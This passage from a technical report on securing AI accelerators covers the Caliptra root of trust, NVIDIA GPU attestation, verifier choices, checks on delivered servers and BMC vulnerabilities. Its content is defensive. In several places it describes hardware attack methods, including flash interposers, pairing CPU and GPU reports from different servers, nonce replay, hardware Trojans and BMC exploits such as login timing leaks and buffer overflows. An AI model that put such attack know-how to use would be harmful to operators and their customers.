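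The older "passive mode" gives Caliptra less control. The host chip's own permanent code loads the firmware and sends Caliptra the measurements. Caliptra can protect and sign what it receives, but it can't verify that the host reported the right hash. The specification lists manipulated measurements from the host as a threat but gives no countermeasure. A buyer should therefore ask whether an accelerator contains Caliptra and which mode it uses.

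### A record that firmware can't erase

Caliptra keeps its measurements in 32 registers of 384 bits each. Software can only "extend" a register, which replaces the old value R with a hash of that value and the new measurement m together:

R₍new₎ = H(R₍old₎ ‖ m)

The symbol ‖ means joining the two pieces of data end to end. Each new value depends on all the earlier ones, so the final value depends on which measurements arrived and in what order.

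Recording every version a machine has run matters most for updates that take effect without a restart, which cloud providers like because customers' work can continue. Suppose one machine moves from version A to B to C, while another goes straight from A to C. Both now run C, but if B turns out to be malicious, the owner needs to know which machine ran it, because B might have altered something that C still relies on.

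Caliptra keeps two registers for each of its two firmware stages. One describes the current version, and the other holds a cumulative hash of every version since the last cold start. If one machine has run versions A, B and C and another only A and C, their cumulative hashes differ even though both now run C. A separate log lists the versions in order. A verifier recomputes the hash from the log and checks that it matches the register. The log needs no protection, because deleting B from it would produce a hash that doesn't match.

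Version B could have tampered with other measurements that Caliptra keeps in ordinary memory, but it couldn't have removed itself from the register. If B is still running, the verifier shouldn't trust B's report of the register, but it can reject the machine anyway because the first firmware stage put B's hash in the runtime certificate. The verifier gets this evidence through a standard exchange of messages with the chip.

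The measurements also include whether someone has unlocked the chip for debugging, which could let an operator read a customer's data. Caliptra clears its secrets before the chip enters its debug state.

### Changing owners

Caliptra's firmware needs a signature from the manufacturer and another from the owner. A cloud provider can therefore review an update and decide whether to accept it. If the provider burns a hash of its public key into the fuses, the chip runs only firmware that the provider has signed. Without that hash, the chip accepts whichever owner key arrives with the firmware, but it uses a hash of that key to derive its later secrets and includes the hash in a certificate. If someone steals a server and installs firmware signed by a different owner, the chip derives different secrets, and a verifier can see the changed hash in the certificate.

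Version 2.1 offers a way to transfer ownership so that a new owner can endorse the code, according to the CHIPS Alliance release notice (2025). Fuses are less flexible, and earlier owners may have filled both slots for added secrets before a second-hand buyer gets the chip. The buyer can still use the chip but then has to rely on secrets set while someone else had it.

Engineers are working on identities that owners can renew. CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed two such projects in its October 2026 conference programme. Google and AMD engineers described a procedure that lets data-centre operators and their tenants install their own certificates. The chip ties each certificate request to its existing identity and measurements, so an attacker can't easily substitute a key from another machine. Caliptra's developers expect Caliptra to adopt this procedure. Microsoft engineers proposed refreshing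 a chip's certificates from its internal secrets without many more fuses. Neither approach would fix a chip whose original secret leaked before the owner received the chip, unless the enrolment itself is secure.

### Post-quantum cryptography

A large enough quantum computer could calculate private keys from the elliptic-curve public keys that most chips use today. An attacker with one could then sign malicious firmware or forge a chip's certificate. This is a particular problem for a root of trust, because some of its code is fixed at manufacture and the chip may stay in use for many years.

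Caliptra adds a second signature to its certificates using ML-DSA-87, an algorithm designed to resist quantum computers. If the verifier checks both signatures, a forger has to break both algorithms. Manufacturers can also sign firmware with ML-DSA-87 or with LMS, an older method built from hashes. In Caliptra, each LMS key can sign 32,768 times, and the manufacturer can have up to 32 keys.

Version 2.1 also supports ML-KEM, which lets two devices agree on an encryption key. Bryankel presents the new cryptography as protection against attackers who record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when they have a quantum computer, but only ML-KEM helps with that. Old signature algorithms need to be replaced by the time a quantum computer can forge signatures, because a forged signature is useful only while somebody still relies on the old algorithm.

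Post-quantum protection requires longer signatures and more logic gates. An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for the elliptic-curve signature. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, a set of Microsoft conference slides (Kelly, 2025), lists 1,640,145 logic gates in the Caliptra subsystem. The post-quantum accelerator, Adams Bridge, accounts for 521,368 of them, or about 32%.

### What outsiders can inspect

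Anyone can read Caliptra's hardware code and firmware, run its tests and see how much of the design the tests cover, which outsiders can't do with the proprietary root of trust in most chips. Bryankel says the founding companies check each release and independent firms carry out formal verification.

NCC Group (2023), a security company, audited Caliptra's published code for Microsoft. It consulted the hardware design when necessary, but the design was not explicitly part of the audit. NCC Group found 26 vulnerabilities, which Caliptra's developers addressed before the report was published. These findings are a good argument for open code, but the audit came before version 2.0, so it did not cover the subsystem or the post-quantum accelerator. Google, Microsoft and lowRISC, an open-source chip organisation, have expanded the tests of individual blocks for version 2.2.

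A company that builds Caliptra into an accelerator still controls several things that its security depends on:

- **The physical chip.** The company chooses the layout, the fuses and their shielding, and the electrical noise source behind the random numbers. The open design covers none of these.
- **Settings and connections.** The company decides how the rest of the chip tells Caliptra whether debugging is open. The integration guide from CHIPS Alliance also lets it fix which component may use Caliptra's fuse registers.
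- **Provisioning.** The company or its contractor puts in the secrets and issues the certificates.
- **Everything else on the chip.** Most of an accelerator's circuits and firmware remain private. Caliptra can report a firmware hash, but nobody outside can tell from the hash what the code does.

Keysight, which sells Caliptra trademark audits, says in *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness* that manufacturers must pass one before they may claim to use Caliptra. Buyers should ask for the result, because the rules require the manufacturer to use the main blocks unchanged. The audit can't replace inspecting the silicon to check that the factory built the published design.

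The founding companies that check each release also have a commercial interest in it. NVIDIA and AMD sell accelerators, and Google and Microsoft design their own.

### Which accelerators contain Caliptra

Some AI accelerators shipping in 2026 may contain Caliptra, but no company appears to have publicly confirmed that a particular one does. Caliptra's founders have mostly announced plans or described their general architecture.

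SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, an early article on the project, said that Google and Microsoft aimed to put Caliptra in their own chips in 2024, with AMD following soon after. The specification says that Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. But *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* (Menting, 2025) found that no vendor had announced a product line by December 2025. Menting, an ABI Research analyst, expected progress to speed up in 2026.

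Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture* describes Caliptra as helping to protect "each silicon package". Read literally, this would include TPUs, but it doesn't establish which generations have Caliptra. AMD advertises device-level attestation for its Helios racks of MI455X accelerators, but a chip can provide attestation without Caliptra. NVIDIA helped found the Caliptra project, yet Menting reports that its GPUs use a proprietary root of trust.

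A buyer who wants Caliptra should therefore ask the supplier to name the exact chip, version and mode in writing, because "Caliptra-compatible" or "supports attestation" isn't specific enough.

### A block in the chip or a separate chip on the board

Older servers often rely on a separate security chip on the motherboard, which can check the firmware in flash memory before other components use it and restore a good copy if necessary. The Open Compute Project, where Caliptra began, argues that confidential computing requires every chip or package to prove that it can be trusted.

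The main weakness of a separate security chip is its wiring. An attacker with access to the board can fit an interposer, a device that sits on the connection to the flash memory. It can supply approved firmware when the security chip reads the flash and altered firmware when the accelerator does. The security chip then reports a correct hash of code that the accelerator never ran. CHIPS Alliance says attackers with reasonable skill can do this. A block inside the accelerator can hash the code after it arrives, so an attacker would have to tamper with the accelerator itself, which is much harder. This advantage is smaller in passive mode, where Caliptra relies on the host's permanent code to submit the right hash.

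Identity is also stronger when it is built into the accelerator. A separate identity chip proves only its own presence, so someone could swap the accelerator next to it or move the identity chip to another board.

Separate chips are easier to replace. If researchers find a flaw in an integrated block's permanent code, no update can remove it, and the owner may have to scrap an accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars. With a separate chip, the owner may only need a new security module or motherboard. A thief or dishonest technician can also replace a separate chip more easily, so the owner should register the new chip's identity as carefully as the old one's.

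Firmware updates are also simpler to manage from a separate chip. An operator can use one design to control updates for processors and accelerators from many manufacturers, and can block a faulty version from loading even if its manufacturer signed it. With integrated blocks, the chip's manufacturer usually makes these decisions, though Caliptra's second signature gives the owner some control.

An integrated root of trust also makes the buyer depend heavily on one company, which designs the accelerator, arranges its manufacture, provisions its secrets and vouches for its identity. A separate chip from another supplier provides some independent evidence, but only about what it can observe from outside the accelerator. Sharing Caliptra between manufacturers reduces dependence on any one company's private design, but it could also spread a single flaw across processors, accelerators and storage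 drives.

Large cloud providers combine roots of trust inside and outside the chip package. Google Cloud uses Caliptra inside chip packages and a separate Titan chip that guards the boot flash. Kelly shows a similar arrangement at Microsoft, with Caliptra alongside a platform root of trust on a removable management module. Ordinary GPU buyers can't choose the root of trust inside the GPU, but they can choose the server and ask for a separate security chip from a company other than the GPU's designer.

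## Checking an accelerator's attestation report

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs are the best example of how to check an attestation report, because the company describes the procedure in detail.

Much of NVIDIA's system is closed, so outside researchers have had to work out parts of it themselves. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), from IBM and Ohio State University, intercepted messages between NVIDIA's software and an H100 GPU. An earlier version of the study, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), gives more detail about the attestation check.

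The GPU can't on its own provide confidential computing. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine (VM), a TEE that Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP creates on the server's main processor. The operator's software starts the VM and carries its messages to the GPU. NVIDIA's driver, the program that controls the GPU, runs inside the VM.

### The check from start to finish

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry group DMTF, defines the messages that a requester uses to ask a device, the responder, for certificates and measurements and to agree on encryption keys with it. In NVIDIA's system, the driver is the requester and firmware on the GPU is the responder. When the driver loads, the two carry out a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which gives them a shared secret without either sending it. They then derive 44 keys from the secret to protect different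 kinds of traffic.

The check itself has seven steps:

1. The verifier generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, specifies at least 128 bits, so nobody can guess it in advance.
2. The driver sends the nonce to the GPU in an SPDM request. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce and 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It signs the report with its attestation key, which it derives from its start-up measurements, much as in DICE.
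3. The verifier assembles a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and its permanent identity. The driver supplies the other three, for NVIDIA's provisioning authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root key. The verifier throws away the root certificate it received and uses its own copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise invent the whole chain.
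4. The verifier asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of these certificates, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). A sample reply in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* gives a certificate's status as "good" and promises the next update a day later.
5. The verifier checks the report's signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. The verifier reads the firmware and driver versions from the report and downloads a reference integrity manifest (RIM) for each. A RIM is a file of reference values signed by NVIDIA. After checking the RIM's own signature and certificates, the verifier compares its values with the measurements in the report.
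7. The customer's software decides whether to use the GPU. If it accepts the result, it can switch the GPU to its "ready" state and release work or keys.

A customer who uploads a model before reading the attestation report has already given it to a machine that may have been tampered with. In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, NVIDIA recommends that the model stay encrypted until the VM and GPU pass attestation, and that the customer send the decryption key only then. NVIDIA says this typically happens once, at start-up, so a customer who runs the same VM for months has to schedule further checks or rely on an old result.

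When NVIDIA's own service checks the report, it returns a signed token containing a list of results, which NVIDIA calls claims and defines in *GPU Claims*. They include whether the measurements matched, whether secure boot was on, whether debugging was off, and an overall verdict. Customers shouldn't rely on the verdict alone because, according to Nertney, the service's policy can accept a report in which some measurements don't match if NVIDIA already knows the reason. The customer's policy can be stricter, for example by requiring particular firmware versions.

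### What the measurements cover and omit

The "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself. A reply in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, explained this to a user who had modified the driver's kernel module, the part that runs within the operating system, and found that the GPU still passed. The GPU also measures its fuses and its VBIOS, the firmware stored in flash memory.

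This is a serious omission because the driver holds the keys that protect traffic to the GPU. A malicious driver could leak them to the operator even if the GPU's report correctly showed that its firmware was fine. The CPU's report therefore has to cover the VM's software, including the driver.

| Part of the system | In the GPU's report? | Where other evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|
| VBIOS, firmware loaded by the driver, security fuses | Yes | |
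| NVIDIA's kernel driver and the customer's software | No | The CPU's report |
| The GPU's circuits and memory dies | No | Inspection or special testing |
| Network cards and the server's BMC | No | Their own reports, and the operator's monitoring |
| The machine's location | No | The operator, or a visit |

Even for the parts it covers, the comparison with reference values shows only that the GPU runs what NVIDIA published. The forum user also asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, but nobody answered. Most of the firmware is closed, so a customer can't build it from source and compare the hashes. If NVIDIA signed a RIM for firmware with a back door, every verifier would accept that firmware.

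Gu and colleagues couldn't establish which of the GPU's processors produces the report. It is SEC2 in NVIDIA's patents but the Foundation Security Processor in an NVIDIA conference talk. They consider the difference unimportant because users have to trust both processors. It would matter to a laboratory that had only enough money to photograph the circuits that guard the GPU's keys.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether confidential mode provides the protection customers would expect after a passing report. The mode should hide most of the GPU's control registers from the operator. When the group read all 4.2 million positions in the register space, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, whose meaning NVIDIA hasn't published. The group also found that the contents of commands sent to the GPU were encrypted, but details such as their number and position in the queue were not.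 An attestation report can therefore confirm that the protection is on, but not that it prevents all leaks.

### Combining the CPU's report with the GPU's

A customer needs both reports. Intel's Trust Authority service collects them separately and returns the results in one token (Intel, 2026). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes customers of TDX machines checking the same two reports.

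A valid CPU report and a valid GPU report can come from different machines. Each chip signs its report with its own key, and neither report has to identify the other chip. Suppose a dishonest operator has two servers. Server A has a genuine CPU, but its GPU is not in confidential mode. Server B has a GPU that would pass attestation. The operator forwards the customer's nonce to both servers and returns A's CPU report with B's GPU report. Both reports have valid signatures and the right nonce, but the customer's work runs on A's unprotected GPU.

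Sending both chips the same nonce doesn't prevent this, because it shows only that they responded to the same request. Putting the results in one token doesn't prevent it either. Intel explicitly allows the GPU to be in a different server from the VM.

The software inside the VM can make the connection. It should request the report from the GPU it shares encryption keys with, check the report inside the VM, and refuse to send data to any other GPU. The customer then uses the CPU's report to confirm that the VM is running this software. TDX and SEV-SNP reports also have a 64-byte field that the VM can fill. If the VM puts a hash of the GPU's report there, the CPU signs it, and an outside verifier can tell which GPU the VM accepted.

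This works only if the CPU's report covers everything that could interfere. The report normally measures what the VM loads at launch, so if the VM later reads the driver from a disk that the operator can alter, the measurement may not include the driver. One solution is dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each block of a disk against a tree of hashes. The launch measurement then needs to include only the hash at the top of the tree. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who breaks into the VM can still defeat these checks, because the VM has the privileges to configure the GPU and handles all the data before the GPU does.

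A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), moves part of the job into hardware. Trusted components on the CPU side authenticate the GPU and set up an encrypted PCIe link. The GPU can then read the VM's protected memory directly. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) notes that both the CPU and the GPU must support TDISP, and that any PCIe switch between them must let the encrypted traffic through. TDISP had not yet reached mainstream software in May 2026, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026).

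Even if the two reports were perfectly linked, the customer wouldn't know where the machine is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) lists this as a limit of manufacturers' attestation. Encryption protects the traffic wherever the GPU is, but location still matters because NVIDIA's system isn't meant to stop sophisticated physical attacks. A customer may accept that risk in a guarded data centre but not in an unknown warehouse.

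### Blackwell, Rubin and groups of GPUs

The check for a single GPU is the same on Blackwell as on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* tells developers to use the same software and expect the same claims. Among Blackwell products, the RTX PRO 6000, HGX B200 and HGX B300 support confidential computing, but the GB10 chip in NVIDIA's small DGX Spark computer doesn't, according to a reply in the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*. Buyers should get written confirmation that the exact product they are buying supports it.

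NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations differ more when a customer uses several GPUs, which large models require. NVIDIA connects the GPUs with NVLink, a fast link that usually runs through switch chips. Hopper doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic, so its multi-GPU mode gives one customer the whole group of GPUs and treats the links between them as private. Blackwell encrypts the traffic, and several customers can share the switches.

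In work from the confidential-computing company Phala, Yin and Wang tested this on a server with eight B300 GPUs. They ran two customers' VMs at once, each with two GPUs, and each VM detected only its own GPUs. Each customer can check the CPU and GPU reports and the apparent health of the links.

The Fabric Manager, a program on the operator's side, divides up the switches and writes the routing tables. Customers can't check the program or the tables. Encryption should limit what a misdirected transfer reveals, but customers have no signed evidence that the routes are correct. Yin and Wang suggest running the Fabric Manager in a VM that can be attested and signing the routing tables.

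The problem is larger for NVIDIA's next generation, the Vera Rubin NVL72. VentureBeat reports that the system, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among the 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a rack. Partners were due to start selling it in the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* already lists Rubin alongside Hopper and Blackwell.

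In June, a talk at the CC Summit (2026) called it a challenge to treat dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system. Gu and colleagues tested one H100 at a time, so their findings can't show how well a whole rack works as one. A buyer considering Rubin should ask for a sample report and check whether it includes the switches and the software that controls them.

### Choosing who runs the verifier

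A customer can send the report to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), run a verifier itself, or use another company's service. All three depend on NVIDIA's certificates and reference values, so none protects against a dishonest NVIDIA. They differ in whose servers have to be working and how much outsiders learn.

| | NVIDIA's remote service | Verifier run by the buyer | Intel Trust Authority |
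|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the GPU's report | NVIDIA | The buyer | NVIDIA, or a local verifier that Intel's service uses |
| What has to be online | NRAS, for every check | NVIDIA's RIM and OCSP services, or recent copies of their data | Intel's service, and NVIDIA's services behind it |
| Offline use | No | Possible with stored data, which can become outdated | No |
| What outsiders can learn | NVIDIA receives the report and the GPU's unique identity, and may record the IP address | NVIDIA can see requests for certificate status and reference values | Intel receives both reports, and NVIDIA normally receives the GPU's |

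NRAS is the easiest to set up. In its terms of use, NVIDIA (2026) reserves the right to collect IP addresses and certificates that uniquely identify a GPU, and promises to delete the data when it no longer needs it. A company that checks every GPU this way could reveal to NVIDIA how many it runs and how often it restarts them. Commercial use requires a paid licence, which includes a service-level agreement.

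Buyers can keep the report in-house by running their own verifier, and NVIDIA publishes the code for one. But with default settings, NVIDIA's verifier still contacts the company for reference values and revocation status, so it fails on a network with no outside connection. Each query about a GPU's certificate also reveals to NVIDIA which GPU the buyer is checking.

For isolated sites, NVIDIA offers software called Trust Outpost, which stores RIM and OCSP data on the buyer's premises. According to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, the software is available only by agreement with the company.

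A buyer can store reference values for longer than revocation data, because the correct hashes for a given firmware version shouldn't change, while a certificate's status can change at any time. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* lets buyers choose how long to keep an OCSP reply, but a buyer that keeps one for a week could go on accepting a certificate for days after NVIDIA revokes it. NVIDIA's claims also record whether each reply contains a fresh nonce. A stored reply can't contain one, so an offline site needs a policy that accepts older replies up to a fixed age.

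Intel's service is convenient for customers who want one token for both chips, but it is less independent than the term "third-party verifier" suggests. It checks the CPU's report itself and normally forwards the GPU's to NRAS. If NRAS doesn't respond, Intel issues no token, and a long delay can make the nonce expire. Intel can use a local verifier instead, but that verifier still gets its reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA. For a TDX machine, Intel also made the CPU it is checking.

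Cloud providers may store NVIDIA's data on their customers' behalf. NVIDIA's terms require them to publish how often they do so and to tell customers promptly about revocations. The terms also forbid providers to block customers from using NVIDIA's services directly. Customers should use those services at least occasionally, for comparison. If the operator runs the only verifier and just announces the result, the customer has to trust the operator.

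A customer protecting valuable model weights would do best to run a verifier on a machine the cloud operator doesn't control, or inside a VM the customer has already checked. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) is probably adequate for a small company renting one GPU, since the company is mainly concerned about the cloud operator, not NVIDIA.

### Four reports and what happens to them

Intel's documentation includes a sample of a valid report for a Blackwell GPU with driver 590.48.01 and VBIOS 97.00.D9.00.35. The nonce matches, the certificates are valid and unrevoked, the measurements agree with the reference values, secure boot is on and debugging is off. If the CPU's report also passes and the VM has confirmed that this is the GPU it is using, the customer has good evidence that a genuine GPU started approved firmware, and can release the key.

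An operator could save this report, load altered firmware the next day and send the same report again. The signature would still be valid, but the check would fail because the report contains yesterday's nonce instead of the new one. Changing the nonce would invalidate the signature.

NRAS also stores each nonce it processes for a GPU and rejects any repeat within 24 hours. But according to Nertney, each of NVIDIA's server instances keeps its own list in memory, so a repeated request might succeed on another instance. The customer should check that the nonce in the final token matches the one it generated. It should also generate the nonce on a machine the operator can't control, because an operator who can choose the nonce can reuse an old one and replay the matching report.

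An attestation report from a GPU running **genuine but outdated firmware** can pass, which may surprise buyers who expect attestation to require the latest version. The verifier downloads the reference values for the version that the GPU reports, so old firmware matches its own old values and the measurement check succeeds.

NVIDIA can stop this by revoking the certificate behind the old RIM, which makes NRAS reject the report. Until then, the customer has to set a minimum version. For example, Gu and colleagues' H100 ran VBIOS 96.00.61.00.01, while NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* require at least 96.00.D9.00 for one confidential mode on the H100. A customer could adopt the same minimum and reject the older version. But that minimum is a compatibility requirement, so the customer also needs to follow NVIDIA's security notices and raise the minimum when NVIDIA discloses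 a serious flaw.

Customers should also decide in advance whether to reject a GPU when a certificate is "on hold". This is a form of revocation, and NVIDIA's claims include a separate warning for it. Rejecting the GPU is safer, but a hold on a widely used RIM could then stop thousands of machines at once.

Suppose a foundry employee adds a Trojan to a GPU's arithmetic circuits. The chip still receives a valid certificate, loads approved firmware, measures it correctly and signs the report with the proper key, so the report passes every check.

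A chip with a hardware Trojan can pass attestation even when every step works correctly, because no step measures the wiring. The measured fuses record only settings, which are the same with or without the Trojan. A Trojan in the security processor could also leak the attestation key or sign false measurements. A stricter policy or a different verifier would not detect the Trojan in either case.

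NVIDIA sometimes claims more for attestation than this. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that manufacturers' methods give buyers confidence that nobody meaningfully modified the hardware during shipping without detection. That claim is reasonable for altered GPU firmware or a counterfeit without a valid key, but too strong for an extra component on the board that leaves the GPU's firmware unchanged. NVIDIA also advertises its attestation suite as a way to "establish absolute trust" in GPUs, which checking firmware hashes cannot do.

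### Accelerators from AMD, Google, AWS and Microsoft

Every large accelerator maker describes a root of trust, but many of these only support internal checks. A security chip may refuse to start altered firmware, or report it to the operator's management system, without giving the customer anything to verify. Customers can verify a chip themselves only if they can supply a nonce, receive a report signed by that chip, and check it against certificates and reference values that the manufacturer makes available.

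| Company | Protection it describes for its accelerators or the servers around them | Evidence available to customers |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Secure boot and a root of trust in the GPU | A signed report, with certificate and reference-value services that customers can use |
| AMD | Device-level attestation in Helios racks of MI455X accelerators | Unclear whether a customer renting the rack can request and check the report |
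| Google | Titan security chips, with Caliptra inside chip packages | elsiejang1 reports that TPUs don't yet support confidential computing |
| AWS | The Nitro system, which isolates customers' virtual machines from the operator | Signed reports on the software in some virtual machines; unclear whether Trainium chips sign any for customers |
| Microsoft | Caliptra, a platform root of trust and a security chip called Cerberus | Unclear whether customers can check its own Maia chips |

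*dotmagazine's Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) compares NVIDIA's Hopper with Google's Titan-backed TPU v5p and Microsoft's Cerberus as examples of hardware roots of trust. The comparison is fair for start-up protection, but it can mislead a customer who wants proof. Even if Titan reliably blocked bad firmware on a TPU server, the customer would have to trust Google's claim that it had. This may change, since *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, treats confidential computing on TPUs as currently unavailable rather than technically impossible.

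Attestation for one cloud product can also be mistaken for attestation of another. A confidential VM on an AMD processor produces a signed report about the processor and the VM, but that report isn't evidence about an AMD GPU in the same server. Likewise, a cloud company may support NVIDIA's attestation on rented H100s without offering attestation for its own chips.

The differences matter to labs that use several suppliers. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs models on AWS's Trainium, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. elsiejang1 argues that model weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that handles them. A lab could keep its most sensitive weights on accelerators that it can check, but it then couldn't use much of its computing capacity for them. Otherwise, it needs another reason to trust each provider whose accelerators it can't check, such as an independent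 audit of the provider's internal checks or the right to send its own inspectors.

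## Accepting delivered servers and monitoring the parts around the accelerator

An accelerator's attestation report covers only one of the dozens of parts in a server. The buyer also has to check that the rest of the machine is what the factory shipped, preferably before it joins the network. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown and colleagues, 2022), a NIST practice guide, shows how to do this for laptops and servers. Manufacturers store information about the parts inside each device, and buyers check it with commercial and open-source tools on delivery and again while the device is in use. The guide is not specific to AI hardware, so a buyer of GPU servers has to extend it to the accelerators and their network cards.

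### Seven checks on arrival

1. Staff compare the numbers on the seals with numbers that the factory sent separately, and the custody record with the freight company's documents. They set aside any server with a broken seal or an unexplained gap in its record, without switching it on.
2. They check each server's serial number against the order and obtain its platform certificate, a list of the server's parts that the manufacturer has signed.
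3. They open some of the servers and compare what they see with the factory's component list, looking for extra parts as well as missing ones.
4. They start each server on an isolated network with no route to the internet or to working machines. Software reads the model and serial number of every part it can detect and compares them with the certificate.
5. They compare the firmware on each component with the manufacturer's reference values, and check the accelerators' attestation reports.
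6. They reinstall the firmware from copies that they obtained directly from the manufacturers, and replace the factory's settings, accounts and passwords.
7. They register the server's identities and give it the credentials it needs to join the fleet. A server with an unresolved alert gets none.

The isolation in step 4 has to start before anyone plugs in the power cable. According to conference slides by HD Moore, founder of the network-security company runZero, the baseboard management controller (BMC) starts as soon as it has power and listens for network connections before anyone presses the server's power button. On some servers, the BMC also shares a network port with the main machine, so leaving the management port unplugged doesn't isolate the BMC (Moore, in *Lights Out*).

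Staff should finish step 5 before they start step 6, because reinstalling the firmware destroys the evidence of any tampering. They should still reinstall it on servers that pass, in case the check missed something.

For step 7, the Trusted Computing Group says a cloud operator's verifier should check whether an approved company made the device, whether the operator tracked it properly through the supply chain, and whether it is in the expected data centre. The verifier should also check that the device's software comes from an approved source and is the exact version intended for that machine. An accelerator's own report can't show whether it was tracked properly or where it is, so the verifier also needs the operator's delivery records.

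A platform certificate also names the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that holds a secret key. The TPM can prove it is the one named in the certificate, which makes it hard to pass off another server as the one the factory shipped. If the manufacturer later changes a part, it can issue an additional certificate recording the change.

This comparison works well against mistakes and crude substitutions, such as a missing drive or the wrong network card, but it is much weaker against a careful attacker. Many parts report their own model and serial number, and a counterfeit can report the numbers of the part it replaces. An added chip may report nothing, in which case the software won't list it. Monta Elkins soldered such a chip into a Cisco firewall. Finding an added chip takes a visual inspection or an X-ray, and the inspector needs photographs of a genuine board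 for comparison.

### Why the parts around the accelerator matter

| Part | What an altered one could do | Evidence a buyer may be able to get |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | Restart the server, replace firmware and, on some models, read and change the server's memory | Measurements from a separate root of trust |
| Network card | Copy or alter traffic; some can also reach the server's memory | The card's own attestation report, if it produces one |
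| Switches between GPUs | Misdirect data or disrupt a training run | On some servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, NVIDIA's attestation also measures the four switches |
| Storage drive | Supply altered software or model files | Hashes of the files after the server has read them |
| Power controller | Shut the server down, or cause errors by changing the voltage | Often only a version number and a log |

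An attacker could also use one of these parts to attack another. Moore describes an internal management bus that connects the BMC to network cards, power supplies, GPUs and other components. The BMC requests a description from each part, but nothing on this bus authenticates the replies. Some BMC firmware mishandles malformed replies, which could let an attacker take over the BMC. A counterfeit power supply or a second-hand adapter board might therefore give an attacker a way into the BMC, even though neither has access to the model.

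The Open Compute Project, whose members include the large cloud companies, warns that cloud providers can't rely on purchase agreements alone. Its design for checking a server's components lets the server, its BMC or an outside service request evidence from each component's root of trust. An outside service is the safest choice because a hijacked BMC that checks the evidence itself could falsely report that every component passed, even though it couldn't forge the components' signed responses to a fresh nonce.

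### What researchers found in BMCs

NVIDIA's DGX H100 servers rely on baseboard management controllers (BMCs), which can update firmware, change start-up settings and control a server's screen and keyboard. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how NVIDIA's security researchers examined widely used BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), work they presented in 2023. Working from a copy of the firmware without its source code, they found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine.

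One attack exploited the BMC's login, which compared usernames one character at a time and stopped at the first wrong character, so its response time revealed how much of a guess was correct. With a valid username, the researchers could obtain a hash of the password and try to crack it on their own computers. The weakness that exposed the hash had been public since 2013. In another attack, they used an interface to download the whole password database, which the BMC had encrypted but stored next to the decryption keys.

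A third flaw let them run their own code on the BMC without logging in. They sent an overlong input that spilled into neighbouring memory and redirected the program. The BMC firmware had none of the standard defences that make this much harder on modern operating systems, such as placing programs at unpredictable addresses.

The researchers used the BMC to change the server's start-up settings and take control of its operating system without a password. Secure boot was off on that server, but they confirmed that they could also turn it off from the BMC by writing directly to the server's flash memory. An attacker with the same access could alter the server's software every time it started.

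AMI worked with NVIDIA on fixes. But attackers could exploit another flaw in AMI's firmware by falsifying just one line of a web request, and in June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added that flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

Moore's research, presented in August 2026, suggests that the problem is widespread. Moore scanned the internet and, among the machines that answered, classified 83,659 as BMCs. Of the 40,634 machines that responded to IPMI, an old protocol for managing servers remotely, 59% would give a password hash to anyone who asked. IPMI requires this behaviour, so a device that follows the standard can't avoid it.

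Few AI operators are likely to put their BMCs on the public internet, so the figures for private networks are more relevant. Nearly 29% of the BMCs that Moore scanned inside companies had at least one critical vulnerability, according to TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026). TechSpot also reports new flaws that let an attacker get past some login checks by sending messages in the wrong order. The affected products include NVIDIA's BMC software, which is based on the open-source OpenBMC. Moore's company sells tools for finding exposed devices and so benefits from the attention, but other researchers have documented many of the same weaknesses since 2013.

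Moore also used language models to speed up the search. In about a month of heavy model use, the project analysed 282 firmware versions from 40 manufacturers and produced 123 confirmed findings. An attacker could do the same, which is a reason to treat a BMC attack as LoA1, the easiest of the Defense Department's three grades.

### Changing a model from outside the accelerator

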